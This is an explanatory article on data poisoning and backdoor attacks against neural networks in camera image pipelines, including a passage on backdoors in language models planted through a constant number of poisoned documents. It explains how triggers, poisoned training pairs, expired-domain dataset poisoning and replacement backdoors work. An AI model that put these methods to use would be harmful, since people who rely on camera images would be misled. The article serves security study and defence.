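# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on AI models in camera image pipelines

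## How cameras use trained networks, and what a backdoor in one is

A digital camera measures light and then computes a photograph from the measurements. The hardware and software that do this computing are called the image signal processor, or ISP. In many current phones and security cameras, neural networks carry out some of the ISP's steps. Engineers train such a network by feeding it many example images and adjusting it until its output comes close to the answers supplied with the examples. Anyone who can alter the examples can therefore alter what the camera produces. In data poisoning, an attacker changes or adds training examples so that the trained network misbehaves in the way the attacker wants.

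Some poisoning produces a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the network learns in training and shows only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the camera may output a picture of something that was never there or leave out something that was. Otherwise it takes good photographs, so its owner has no reason to suspect anything.

### From sensor to file

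Light passes through a camera's lens and lands on a grid of light-sensitive elements. These elements cannot tell one colour from another, so a mosaic of tiny colour filters covers the grid. In the most common mosaic, the Bayer pattern, each block of four pixels has two green filters, one red and one blue, according to *SoK*, a survey of camera security in self-driving vehicles (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024). Each element collects electrons as light strikes it, up to its capacity, and a circuit turns the amplified count into a digital value.

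The grid of these values is the RAW image. *All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) models each value as the sum of a fixed black level, the amplified electron count and a small rounding error. Some of the counted electrons come from the sensor's heat and electronics rather than from the scene. In low light, fewer photons arrive from the scene, so these electrons make up a larger share of the count, which is why night photographs look grainy.

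Many sensors patch defective pixels or merge several exposures on the chip. The ISP does the rest of the processing. It demosaics the image, estimating the two colours that each pixel did not measure. For a twelve-megapixel photograph, the sensor measures 12 million colour values and the ISP estimates another 24 million, so two-thirds of the colour values are estimates, even in a plain photograph from an old camera. Denoising then removes grain, and colour and tone correction set the white balance, brightness and contrast. If the user has zoomed in beyond the reach of the lens, the camera crops and enlarges the picture, perhaps with super-resolution, which adds finer detail than the sensor recorded. Compression discards some information to make the file smaller. The owner may later edit the file.

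The order and content of these steps vary between makers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the processing blocks in a hardware ISP are proprietary and that their behaviour is unknown to the user. This was true even before any of the blocks contained a neural network.

### What networks do in current cameras

In a traditional ISP, engineers write a mathematical model of the noise and a procedure for removing it. *Neural Invisibility Cloak* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors in camera processing, reports that this works well when real noise follows the model and poorly when it does not. A learned ISP uses a trained network for one or more steps, or for the whole conversion from RAW to colour image, and needs no explicit model of the noise. Many of these networks do restoration, which means they take a degraded image (noisy, rainy, hazy or low-resolution) and produce a cleaner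 one.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues judged that networks able to replace a hardware ISP needed too much computation for anything but offline work, but phone makers have since made that judgement out of date. Apple (2025) said that the iPhone 17 Pro's image pipeline "uses more machine learning" to preserve detail, reduce noise and improve colour accuracy. According to a camera review by Lux, Apple also said in its keynote that it uses deep learning for demosaicing, which is about as early in the ISP as a network can be used. Samsung (2026) advertises an "AI ISP" in the Galaxy S26 Ultra that reduces noise and enhances detail, and has now extended it to the front camera.

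Surveillance cameras have also adopted trained networks, because they have to record at night. Hanwha Vision's *AI Image Enhancements of Wisenet 9* (2025) presents a camera chip that combines AI noise reduction with a conventional ISP, and the company's product page, *Powering the Next Generation Wisenet 9*, describes a dedicated denoising network that works alongside the older noise filter. Hikvision, another large maker of security cameras, was already promoting deep-learning image restoration in October 2024. These are all sales documents, and the claims about picture quality are the companies' own, but they are good evidence that the products contain the networks.

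Google's phones do more than clean up the image. The Pixel 10 Pro's long zoom runs a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on the phone. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* says the model is used to "extrapolate details that the camera sensor couldn't physically capture on its own". Boone and Rathi (2026), in *The Pixel 11 series*, announced that the Pixel 11 Pro extends the feature to 120x. Editing tools then work on the finished file. The iPhone 18 Pro, for instance, offers Clean Up and Extend, which let the owner change a photograph's composition after taking it (Apple, 2026).

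### Training on pairs

Researchers usually train a restoration network on pairs of images, each made up of a degraded image $x$ and the clean target image $y$ that the network should produce from it. For denoising, they can add artificial noise to good photographs and use the originals as targets. For a network that replaces the whole ISP, one public dataset pairs RAW images with target pictures from a high-end DSLR camera, and the network learns to imitate the better camera's output.

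Write $f_\theta$ for the network, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Training searches for the $\theta$ that makes the average error over the dataset $D$ as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\; L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the target. Zhu and colleagues give the simplest common choice, the absolute difference $|f_\theta(x)-y|$ between the two images.

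This formula measures correctness only against the target, not against the actual street at dusk. If a pair has the wrong target, training pushes the network towards the wrong picture by the same process that pushes it towards the right picture for other pairs.

The effect of a few bad training pairs among thousands of good ones depends on whether the network can distinguish the bad from the good. Suppose a network has to output a single brightness value on the usual 0 to 255 scale. It has 1,000 training pairs, and the right answer is always 100. An attacker changes the target to 200 in ten of them. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples the attacker has altered, is 1%.

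If the ten altered inputs look like the other 990, the network has to output the same value for all of them. With squared error as the loss, the best value is the average of the targets, which is 101, so the attacker gains one brightness level. With absolute error, it is the median, which is still 100, so the attacker gains nothing.

If the attacker also puts a small checkerboard in the corner of those ten inputs, the network can output 200 when the checkerboard is present and 100 when it is absent. This reduces its average squared error to zero, from the 99 it would have had by always answering 101. Outputting 200 for a checkerboard adds no error on the honest pairs, because none of them contains one, so training pushes the network toward that rule. The attacker has still altered only ten examples in a thousand, but now controls the network's output for every image with a checkerboard in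 the corner.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) describes the general case by splitting the training loss into two sums, one over the honest examples and one over the poisoned ones. A network with enough spare capacity can make both small at once. The poisoned examples must be consistent with one another, because ten checkerboards with ten unrelated targets would teach the network nothing more useful than an average. Unlike in the toy example, a real network has limited capacity and must discover that the checkerboard matters, and ten examples may be too few. The number needed in practice has to be found by experiment.

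An attacker who runs the training can poison the data and also change other parts of the process, such as the loss function. The result is still a backdoor, because the finished network follows one rule for ordinary images and another for images with the trigger.

### Three things that resemble a backdoor

Indiscriminate poisoning also corrupts the training data, but the attacker wants to make the network worse at everything. The attacker might fill a dataset with mismatched or garbled targets. Anybody who tests the resulting denoiser on a few ordinary photographs will see that it denoises badly, and will probably throw it away. A denoiser with a backdoor has to work well enough on ordinary photographs to pass that test.

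Adversarial examples are harder to distinguish from backdoors. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make an honestly trained network fail, often by changes too small for a person to see. Zhang and colleagues deal with attacks of this kind, and Kühr and colleagues list physical versions in which the attacker sticks a printed pattern on a real object. An adversarial sticker and a backdoor trigger could look identical, but the attackers act at different times. An adversarial attacker acts after training and has to find a pattern that already makes the network fail, whereas a backdoor attacker acts before or during training, picks a pattern, and teaches the network to respond to it. Retraining the network from scratch on clean data would remove the backdoor, but attackers could still find adversarial examples, because honestly trained networks have them too.

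A network that nobody has tampered with can also add false detail. Android Authority reported that an early 100x zoom sample from the Pixel 10 Pro showed a passenger jet with super-thin wings and an engine detached from the wing. The model had too little information and filled the gap incorrectly, which is a risk whenever a network supplies detail that the sensor missed. Google told the same outlet that the diffusion model does not apply to people in a picture, presumably because errors in a face would be worse than errors in a jet.

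An invented detail in a suspicious photograph is weak evidence of a backdoor, because clean networks also invent details. An error that recurs whenever a particular pattern is in view and disappears when the pattern is removed would be much stronger evidence.

### From a wrong label to a wrong picture

Backdoor research began with classifiers, networks that label an image as, for example, "cat" or "stop sign". In their survey, Guo and colleagues date the first demonstrations to 2017. The best known is BadNets, by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, who trained a road-sign classifier to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a small sticker on it. Guo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that sorts pictures of horses, dogs and cats correctly unless the picture contains a golden star, in which case it always answers "dog".

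Success is easy to measure when the target is a classifier. The attacker wants accuracy on ordinary images to stay about the same and wants a high attack success rate, the share of test images containing the trigger that receive the attacker's label. Only the label is wrong, so a person who looks at the horse with the golden star still sees a horse and can correct it.

A backdoor in a learned ISP changes the picture itself, so people and software that use the picture receive the altered version, often with no other version to consult. Zhu and colleagues assume that the camera neither saves the RAW readings nor passes them on. This is reasonable for a security camera but less so for a professional photographer's camera, where the RAW file may survive and give an investigator something to compare with the picture.

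A backdoor in an image network is harder to build than one in a classifier, because it has to produce a whole area of pixels that looks right to a person, not just one wrong label. People notice many kinds of oddity that a detection program would miss. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues planted a simple backdoor in a denoising network that could draw a stop sign that did not exist, or hide a real one behind large squares. The squares hid the sign from software, but a human viewer would find them suspicious at once. Their main attack erases a person and fills the gap with plausible background. This is a form of inpainting, which means filling a missing region with invented content that fits its surroundings. The network also has to keep doing its ordinary job while the backdoor is active, because a frame that suddenly turned grainy would reveal the attack.

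### Measuring how good a picture is

An image network outputs an image rather than a label that can be marked right or wrong, so researchers score its output by comparing images. They use these comparisons to check that the network still performs normally on ordinary inputs and to measure how closely a triggered output matches what the attacker wanted. Four measures are common.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares two images pixel by pixel. Take the difference at each pixel, square it, and average the squares to get the mean squared error (MSE). With 255 as the largest possible pixel value,

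$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and higher is better. A standard denoising benchmark, which Zhu and colleagues also use, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 25 brightness levels. Ignoring clipping at pure black and pure white, the noisy image has an MSE of $25^2 = 625$ and a PSNR of $10\log_{10}(65{,}025/625)$, or about 20.2 dB. When Zhu and colleagues tested an unpoisoned network on a denoising benchmark, it reached 33.4 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of between five and six levels.

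SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows across the two images. A score of 1 means they are identical. LPIPS passes both images through a network that already recognises visual features such as edges and textures, and measures how far apart those features are, so lower is better. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the overall statistics of such features in a large set of output images with those in a set of real ones, and again lower is better. FID needs many images to be reliable; Zhu and colleagues set aside 10,000 for it.

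PSNR and FID can disagree. When the same researchers compared existing inpainting methods, a traditional algorithm called TELEA and a neural method called CoModGAN had nearly the same PSNR, at 21.0 and 21.2 dB, but their FID scores were 2.13 and 0.62. A smooth blur can be fairly close to the true value at every pixel and still look nothing like a real photograph, so PSNR alone is a poor guide to whether a filled-in area would fool anyone.

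Averaging over a whole frame also hides local errors. If 1% of the pixels in a photograph that scores 28.2 dB are changed to be wrong by 50 levels each, the score drops only to about 27.3 dB, even though the wrong patch might be where a person was standing. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure the backdoor's effect only on the affected parts of the image.

The backdoor changed image-quality scores very little on ordinary photographs with no trigger in view. The researchers trained clean and backdoored versions of eight networks, using two network designs for each of four tasks: removing noise, removing rain, removing haze, and converting RAW to colour. On average, the backdoor lowered PSNR from 28.8 to 28.2 dB and SSIM from 0.892 to 0.887, and raised LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.161. The PSNR change corresponds to an increase in typical pixel error of less than one brightness level out of 255. Two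 of the eight networks had a higher PSNR with the backdoor than without it.

The choice of network design affected PSNR more than the backdoor did. The backdoored version of the stronger design, Restormer, matched the clean version of the weaker one, U-Net, on noise removal and beat it on the other three tasks. A camera maker who compared the two on PSNR alone would pick the backdoored network for those three tasks and have no reason to avoid it for noise removal.

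## Who could plant a backdoor, and where they could do it

Picture-quality scores are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, so a camera maker might start by asking who could have planted one. Several people and companies may handle a network or its training data before the camera is finished, and the kind of backdoor each could build depends on what they can change.

### Four possible attackers

The weakest attacker only contributes training images. In *BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker uploads a poisoned dataset to a public website. In *BadRefSR* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a data provider mixes a small number of poisoned examples into a clean set and publishes it. Both attacks target super-resolution networks, and in both the attacker does not know which network the developer will train and cannot control the training. The attacker can alter only the degraded inputs and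 clean targets in the pairs they supply. Zhu and colleagues also consider a contributor, whom they limit to 10% of the training data.

A contributor who has no control over the loss function can partly make up for it through the choice of target images. With an ordinary pixel-by-pixel loss, a network that has to guess what was behind a person tends to average the possibilities and produce a blur. Zhu and colleagues addressed this by training their own network with a loss that penalises blur and using its output as the targets in the poisoned pairs. The victim's network then has one definite image to copy, which it can learn to do with an ordinary loss.

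An outside company that trains the network has far more power because it controls the whole dataset, the training schedule and the loss. Zhu and colleagues mainly study this attacker. They assume that it does not control the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) or the code that runs in the camera, so it can corrupt only the network's weights, the adjustable numbers written earlier as $\theta$. This restriction makes the attack harder to build but also harder to notice. A vendor who wrote the camera's code could add a separate program to find a person and paint over them, but the program would need extra memory and time, and a reviewer might find it. A network with backdoored weights needs exactly as much computation as one with clean weights.

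Someone who publishes pretrained weights has the same control over training, and chooses which architecture to publish. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers without enough data or computing power often download weights from sharing sites such as Hugging Face. The publisher's control ends with the download, and the developer may then fine-tune the network, meaning train it further on other images. But the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks in which the poisoning persists even after fine-tuning on clean data.

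The last attacker is an insider at the camera maker, and what they can change depends on their job. An engineer who assembles the dataset can change inputs and targets without the 10% limit, and one who runs the training can also change the loss. An engineer who writes the camera software can change the code, and so could tamper with pictures without touching the network. A backdoor may still be harder to find in the weights than in the code, because a colleague who can follow code line by line cannot tell what several million numbers do by reading them.

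| Attacker | Inputs and targets | Loss function | Architecture | Code in the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor of images | Only in the pairs supplied | No | No | No |
| Outside training company | All | Yes | Only if it supplies the whole component | Only if it supplies the whole component |
| Publisher of weights | All, until the developer fine-tunes | Yes, until the developer fine-tunes | Yes, but the developer may insist on a standard design | No |
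| Insider | Depends on the job | Depends on the job | Depends on the job | Depends on the job |

### Getting the trigger to the network

All four attackers could use a physical trigger, because it requires no access to the camera. Zhu and colleagues used a cloak with a repeated pattern. In a second version, they stuck a small coloured square from an ordinary printer on a stop sign. Anyone who knows the pattern can trigger the backdoor, so the attacker who planted it could sell the pattern to others.

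The BadSR trigger is a faint, almost invisible disturbance, calculated pixel by pixel, that the attacker adds to the low-resolution file before the network enlarges it. Inside a camera, that file comes from the sensor or an earlier processing step, and a contributor or a publisher of weights has no obvious way to alter it. An insider or vendor who controls the camera's code could alter it, but they could also change the final picture directly, so they would hardly need a backdoor. This kind of trigger makes more sense against software that accepts files from strangers, such as a website that enlarges uploaded photographs.

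Yang and colleagues attack networks that enlarge one image using fine texture borrowed from a second, the reference image. They put the trigger in the reference, for example as a white square in the corner or a colour filter. They argue that users would be slow to notice, since the reference never appears in the output and people look mainly at the enlarged picture. On a phone with two lenses, the second lens might supply the reference, and an object in its view might then carry the trigger. Yang and colleagues altered the reference files digitally, so their results do not show whether a physical object would work.

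### Where the training images come from

Academic work on image restoration relies on a few public datasets. Zhu and colleagues combined four of them, including DIV2K and Flickr2K, to train denoisers. They used a subset of RESIDE for removing haze and the Zurich RAW-to-RGB dataset for replacing the whole ISP. Guo, Wen and colleagues also trained on DIV2K. Because so many developers use the same datasets, one corrupted copy could affect many networks.

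An outsider could corrupt a set like this only by breaking into the server that holds the original or by persuading developers to download an altered copy from somewhere else. The attackers in BadSR and BadRefSR use the second method. Neither method affects a developer who downloaded a clean copy years ago and kept it.

Anyone can post a photograph on the web, but an attacker who does so has limited control over the training pairs, because developers often make the degraded inputs themselves from clean photographs. Suppose an attacker posts a photograph of a person in a patterned cloak, and the developer uses it as the target and adds noise to make the input. The person appears in both images, so the network learns to denoise people in cloaks without removing them. To teach the network to erase the person, the attacker needs a pair in which only the input shows the person, and a developer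 who makes the inputs from the targets will not normally produce one.

An attacker may be able to get around this, for example with a photograph that looks different once software has shrunk it. Still, someone who can only post photographs is in a much weaker position than someone who supplies ready-made pairs. For the same reason, a dataset that developers use as finished pairs, such as the Zurich set, is more useful to an attacker than DIV2K when developers take only DIV2K's clean photographs.

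A maker's own captures are the hardest training data for an attacker to reach. A network that replaces the whole ISP has to learn from RAW images, preferably from the sensor it will serve, and most photographs on the web have already been processed by another camera's ISP. The maker therefore has to photograph scenes with its own hardware and obtain a good target for each. An outsider would have to break into the maker's systems or be hired to take or prepare the pictures. Customers could also tamper with the training data if the maker used federated learning, in which users' devices do part of the training. Goldblum and colleagues note that each user then has complete control over the training data on their own device.

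### Buying part of a web dataset

Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get bad examples into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that an attacker could do this cheaply, even with the largest public collections.

LAION-400M contains about 400 million captioned images, but its maintainers published a list of web addresses and captions rather than the images. Each developer downloads the images from the original websites, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the same addresses. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images. COYO-700M, also distributed as a list of addresses, took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could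 already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. They returned only error messages and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Carlini and colleagues also described an attack for people who can change a page only briefly. Volunteers revert most vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but many training sets use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order. If an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, the snapshot includes the edit even if a volunteer soon removes it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, ignoring bans and limits on editing. They made no edits themselves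 and based the estimate on past snapshots and reversals. The attack mainly concerns text, although some image datasets also point to pictures in Wikipedia articles.

Expired domains are less dangerous than they were. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one bit of an image changes, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. However, three datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper had no such hashes. The check also rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset matched their original hashes, so a developer who requires a match loses about 60% of the available images.

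For cameras, this research matters most for image generators, like the diffusion model behind the Pixel's long zoom, but only if the maker trained them on images from the web. It matters much less for denoisers, because the attacker controls only one image at each web address and, as explained above, needs two that don't match.

### Percentage or absolute number

Whether 40,000 poisoned images would be enough depends on whether a backdoor needs a certain percentage of the training data or a certain number of examples. They would make up about 0.01% of LAION-400M, a hundredth of the lowest poisoning rate that Zhu and colleagues tested, which was 1%. But 40,000 is more than three times the size of the whole training set that Yang and colleagues used, which had 11,871 pairs.

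For language models, the best evidence suggests that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with proportionally more text for the larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough.

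For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1%, about 600 times as much. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

The checkerboard example from the previous section suggests why adding clean data may not remove a backdoor. Another million clean pairs, none with a checkerboard, would lower the poisoning rate but add no evidence against the rule the model learned from the poisoned pairs.

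There are several reasons not to assume that this holds for camera networks. If it did, a single dishonest contractor could supply enough bad pairs to compromise a very large private dataset.

Gibberish is about the easiest output for a model to learn, since any nonsense will do, whereas a camera backdoor has to produce a particular picture or a believable background for whatever scene the camera faces. Souly and colleagues say that they tested a narrow set of backdoors and do not know whether more complex behaviour needs more data. Their trigger was also a fixed string of text, but a cloak folds, turns and changes size in the image as its wearer walks.

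The networks differ as well. The two that Zhu and colleagues used have 6.4 and 7.8 million parameters, so the smallest language model in the other study is more than 75 times larger than either. A small network has less spare capacity for a second rule. But developers usually train restoration networks by going through a small dataset many times, which repeats each poisoned pair and might reduce the number of pairs an attacker needs. Some of these differences may make the attack harder and others easier, and any claim about which matters most would be a guess.

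The published attacks on image restoration do not show whether an attack's strength depends on the number or the percentage of poisoned examples. They vary the poisoning rate on a training set of fixed size, so both rise together. Yang and colleagues' attack became stronger when they poisoned 40% of their 11,871 pairs (about 4,700) instead of 10% (about 1,200). In one test by Guo, Wen and colleagues, the attack success rate rose from 68% at a poisoning rate of 5% to 86% at 10%. They also found that the choice of examples matters, because success fell from 68% to 50% when they poisoned 5% of the data at random instead of picking the most influential examples.

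Carlini and colleagues came closer to an answer for images. They used LAION-400M to train a model that matches pictures to captions, with 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the data. In 60% of trials, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label, so a tiny percentage can be enough to corrupt an image model. But the attack used no trigger and changed the label for one known picture, a much simpler task than repainting part of any photograph with a cloak in it. The missing experiment would keep the number of poisoned pairs constant and train the same restoration network on larger and larger clean datasets.

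### Real cases, and how remote the threat is

Zhu and colleagues, Guo, Wen and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all attacked networks that they had trained themselves, and none reports a backdoor in a camera on sale. Real attacks seem scarce in machine learning generally. Carlini (2023), in *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, a talk on the expired-domain research, said that despite about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning there were "almost no 'real' attacks". Exceptions include the manipulation of the Tay chatbot and of commercial spam filters, which Goldblum and colleagues mention. Both kinds of system learned from what outsiders sent them.

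To check whether anyone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In one dataset they found a single match, owned by a domain-name speculator who was serving advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could examine only a sample of the domains with altered images there. They could do this search because they had the original images, or numerical summaries of them, for comparison. The owner of a security camera that discards its RAW readings has nothing similar, so a camera backdoor could go unreported for a long time.

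If a large phone maker photographs its own training scenes, trains its own networks and writes its own code, an anonymous contributor has no way to get a poisoned pair into the dataset. These practices don't protect against an insider, and the protection is weaker if the maker hires other companies to capture or prepare the images.

It also does not apply to a maker that buys the network from someone else. Zhu and colleagues expect this to happen when a company lacks the data or computing power to do its own training, but they give no figures on how many camera makers outsource it. The NSA, CISA, FBI and Australian Signals Directorate (2025) list the data supply chain and maliciously modified data as two of three significant areas of data security risk in AI systems. Their guidance is for organisations that use AI of any kind, so it is not evidence about cameras in particular.

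Without those figures, nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of the threat, but some of the four attackers are clearly more worrying than others. A stranger who posts photographs on the web has little chance of planting a backdoor in a phone whose maker does all its own training. A supplier that trains the network for a smaller maker of security cameras has a much better chance, because it controls every training pair and the loss function. If it uses a physical trigger, it also never needs access to the camera again.

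## Backdoors that replace the whole image or mislead later software

A supplier that controls a network's training can plant a replacement backdoor, which makes the network output a picture the supplier chose in advance whenever the trigger is present. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) planted such backdoors in denoising and super-resolution networks in *I2I Backdoor* ("I2I" is short for image-to-image). In their scenario, the attacker trains a network and offers it for download. The network cleans or enlarges ordinary photographs correctly, but turns any photograph with the trigger into a picture of a bug.

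They also built a subtler version, in which the photograph still looks right to a person but causes software that analyses it to make mistakes. Two later attacks, BadRefSR and BadSR, try to get similar results by poisoning only the training data, with less success than their papers claim.

### Two jobs that conflict

Write $x$ for an ordinary degraded photograph and $y$ for its clean target, as before, and add $x'$ for a photograph with the trigger and $y^*$ for the attacker's picture. Jiang and colleagues train the network $f_\theta$ on the sum of two losses:

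$$L = \lVert f_\theta(x)-y\rVert_2 + \lVert f_\theta(x')-y^*\rVert_2$$

The restoration loss, on the left, is small when the network restores ordinary photographs well. The backdoor loss, on the right, is small when the network turns photographs containing the trigger into the attacker's picture.

Training is difficult because $x$ and $x'$ can be almost identical while $y$ and $y^*$ are unrelated. Suppose a pixel in a photograph of a dark street should have a brightness of 40, but the same pixel in the attacker's picture has a brightness of 200. Until the network responds differently to images with the trigger, any adjustment that brightens the pixel lowers the backdoor loss and raises the restoration loss. Both losses can fall together only once some part of the network responds to the trigger, and that response must then override the photograph at every pixel. This is nearly the opposite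 of what a denoiser normally does, which is to keep most of its input.

Training adjusts the model in many small steps, and each loss has a step direction that reduces it fastest. Jiang and colleagues report that the directions for the two jobs are often more than 90 degrees apart, so a step that helps one job hurts the other. They tried three published methods of balancing the jobs, one of which removes the part of the backdoor's step that would undo progress on restoration. All three made training converge faster than fixed weights did. With fixed weights, giving the backdoor more weight badly damaged ordinary photographs and hardly improved the triggered ones.

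Despite this, the finished networks showed almost no sign of a conflict. DPIR, a published denoiser, had an SSIM of 0.8936 on ordinary photographs without the backdoor and 0.8939 with it. When the trigger was present, its output matched the attacker's picture with an SSIM of 0.9991, a nearly perfect copy. The tiny improvement on ordinary photographs means nothing, because the test set, CSet8, judging by its name, has only eight pictures. In four other denoisers, the backdoor changed the SSIM on ordinary photographs by −0.011 to +0.007, and every triggered output matched the attacker's picture with an SSIM of at least 0.9986.

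The result held without SSIM when Jiang and colleagues repeated the training with LPIPS as both the loss and the measure. The distance between DPIR's output and the correct photograph rose only from 0.0217 to 0.0228, and when triggered, its output was within 0.003 of the attacker's picture.

The network's weights store the attacker's picture, and the trigger makes the network output it. Jiang and colleagues suggest a harmless use, in which someone hides a secret message in a network as the target picture and a recipient with the trigger recovers it. For an attacker, getting the same picture every time is a serious limitation, because a guard would notice a picture of a bug filling the monitor. A picture of an empty corridor might work better against a fixed camera facing that corridor, at least until the light changed, but Jiang and colleagues did not try it.

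### What makes a good trigger

The preferred trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that has a similar effect on almost any photograph. The attacker calculates it against the target network so that adding it to a photograph pushes the output towards the attacker's picture even before backdoor training. Training then only has to strengthen that tendency. The calculation took between 18 seconds and about two minutes on one graphics card, depending on the network.

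They compared this pattern with six triggers from earlier attacks on classifiers. The table gives results for DPIR, trained with the balancing method that removes conflicting steps. For comparison, the clean network scored 0.8936 on ordinary photographs.

| Trigger | Ordinary photographs (SSIM) | Match with the attacker's picture (SSIM) | Visibility of the trigger (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated pattern | 0.8939 | 0.9991 | 0.0317 |
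| Faint reflection | 0.8863 | 0.9851 | 0.0134 |
| Faint overlay | 0.8832 | 0.9302 | 0.0328 |
| Fixed random noise | 0.8649 | 0.9970 | 0.0568 |
| Colour shift | 0.7953 | 0.9900 | 0.0087 |
| Patch in a corner | 0.7372 | 0.9996 | 0.0071 |
| Photo filter | 0.6800 | 0.9839 | 0.0195 |

Every trigger made the network output the attacker's picture. The triggers differ mainly in how much they degrade ordinary photographs, and therefore in how likely the camera maker is to reject the network. The visibility column is misleading for the patch, which has the lowest LPIPS although anyone would see it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that LPIPS is less sensitive to small local changes.

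The patch's poor result on ordinary photographs is surprising, since a patch is so easy to recognise. A likely reason is that each part of a restoration network's output depends mostly on nearby pixels. The network has to replace the whole photograph, including areas far from the patch where it may not be able to detect it. Results for ESRGAN, which was trained for both denoising and super-resolution, fit this explanation because the network did not handle both ordinary and triggered photographs well in either task. As a denoiser with the patch trigger, it matched the attacker's picture at 0.97 but scored only 0.50 on ordinary photographs, against 0.91 without a backdoor. As a super-resolution network, it scored 0.85 on ordinary photographs but matched the attacker's picture at only 0.27. A pattern that covers the whole frame avoids the problem because every region contains some of it.

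Random noise as a trigger also gave very different results in the two tasks. It cut ESRGAN's ordinary denoising score from 0.91 to 0.59, but in super-resolution it worked almost as well as the calculated pattern. This is probably because a denoiser's ordinary inputs are already noisy, so the trigger looks like noise that the network has to remove.

The middle of the table is less reliable than the top. The colour shift's ordinary score ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 depending on the balancing method, and the paper gives one result for each combination, so some of the gaps between triggers may be due to chance. The reflection and the overlay also had an advantage that an attacker might not always have, because both put a faint copy of the attacker's picture into the photograph and the network could learn to bring out what was already in its input.

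### A normal photograph that misleads software

A security camera's picture often goes first to a program, such as a classifier or an object detector, which draws boxes around the people and cars it finds. An attacker doesn't need to change the picture conspicuously to fool such a program.

In the second version of their attack, Jiang and colleagues add a faint pattern of the kind that makes classifiers fail to the correct, noise-free photograph. The denoiser learns to output this altered photograph when the trigger is present and the unaltered one otherwise. To a person, the altered photograph still looks like a clean picture of the right scene.

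The attacker does not need to know which classifier the victim uses, because patterns calculated against one classifier often fool others. Jiang and colleagues calculated a pattern against ResNet152 and tested it on ResNet50, VGG19 and MobileNetV2. Between 72.5% and 85.9% of triggered photographs fooled these classifiers in tests with five backdoored denoisers. Any wrong label counted as a success, and the attacker did not choose which one.

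These figures appear to include mistakes that the classifiers would have made without the trigger. The paper doesn't report that ordinary error rate, but its accuracy figures show that the classifiers were wrong about 28% to 37% of the time on untriggered photographs that had passed through the same denoisers. If the success rate does include those mistakes, the backdoor adds between 38 and 51 percentage points. For DPIR followed by ResNet50, errors rose from 28.5% to 72.5%, which would still ruin the classifier but is a smaller effect than "72.5% success" suggests.

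Jiang and colleagues also left out an important control. They tested ordinary photographs with clean and backdoored denoisers, but triggered photographs only with backdoored ones. The trigger is itself an adversarial pattern, and some of it might pass through a clean denoiser and cause the classifier to make errors without any backdoor. Testing triggered photographs with a clean denoiser would have shown how many of the errors came from the trigger alone.

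The attacks on object detectors aimed to create false detections, with a success rate between 68% and 87%. The paper reports performance on untriggered photographs as mean average precision, which combines missed objects, false boxes and badly placed boxes into one score, so readers cannot work out what share of those photographs had a false box.

The ordinary error rate also affects how well one defence seems to work. Jiang and colleagues retrained the classifiers on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool, which lowered their accuracy by about 2.8 points. The attack's success rate fell to between 36% and 46%, and they concluded that the defence helps but does not stop the attack. But judging by their original accuracy and the reported drop, the retrained classifiers should already misclassify roughly 31% to 40% of ordinary photographs. On that estimate, the backdoor added at most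 nine points to the error rate, and in one case nothing. The detectors were harder to protect, and the attack still succeeded against them 45% to 60% of the time.

An attacker may not need a trigger. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid (2026) trained super-resolution networks intended to make a classifier mistake war planes for tractor trailers. Their method, AdvSR, responds to the subject of the photograph, so nobody has to alter the scene or the file. Training penalizes the network for poor image quality and, separately, when the classifier labels a war plane correctly or any other subject incorrectly.

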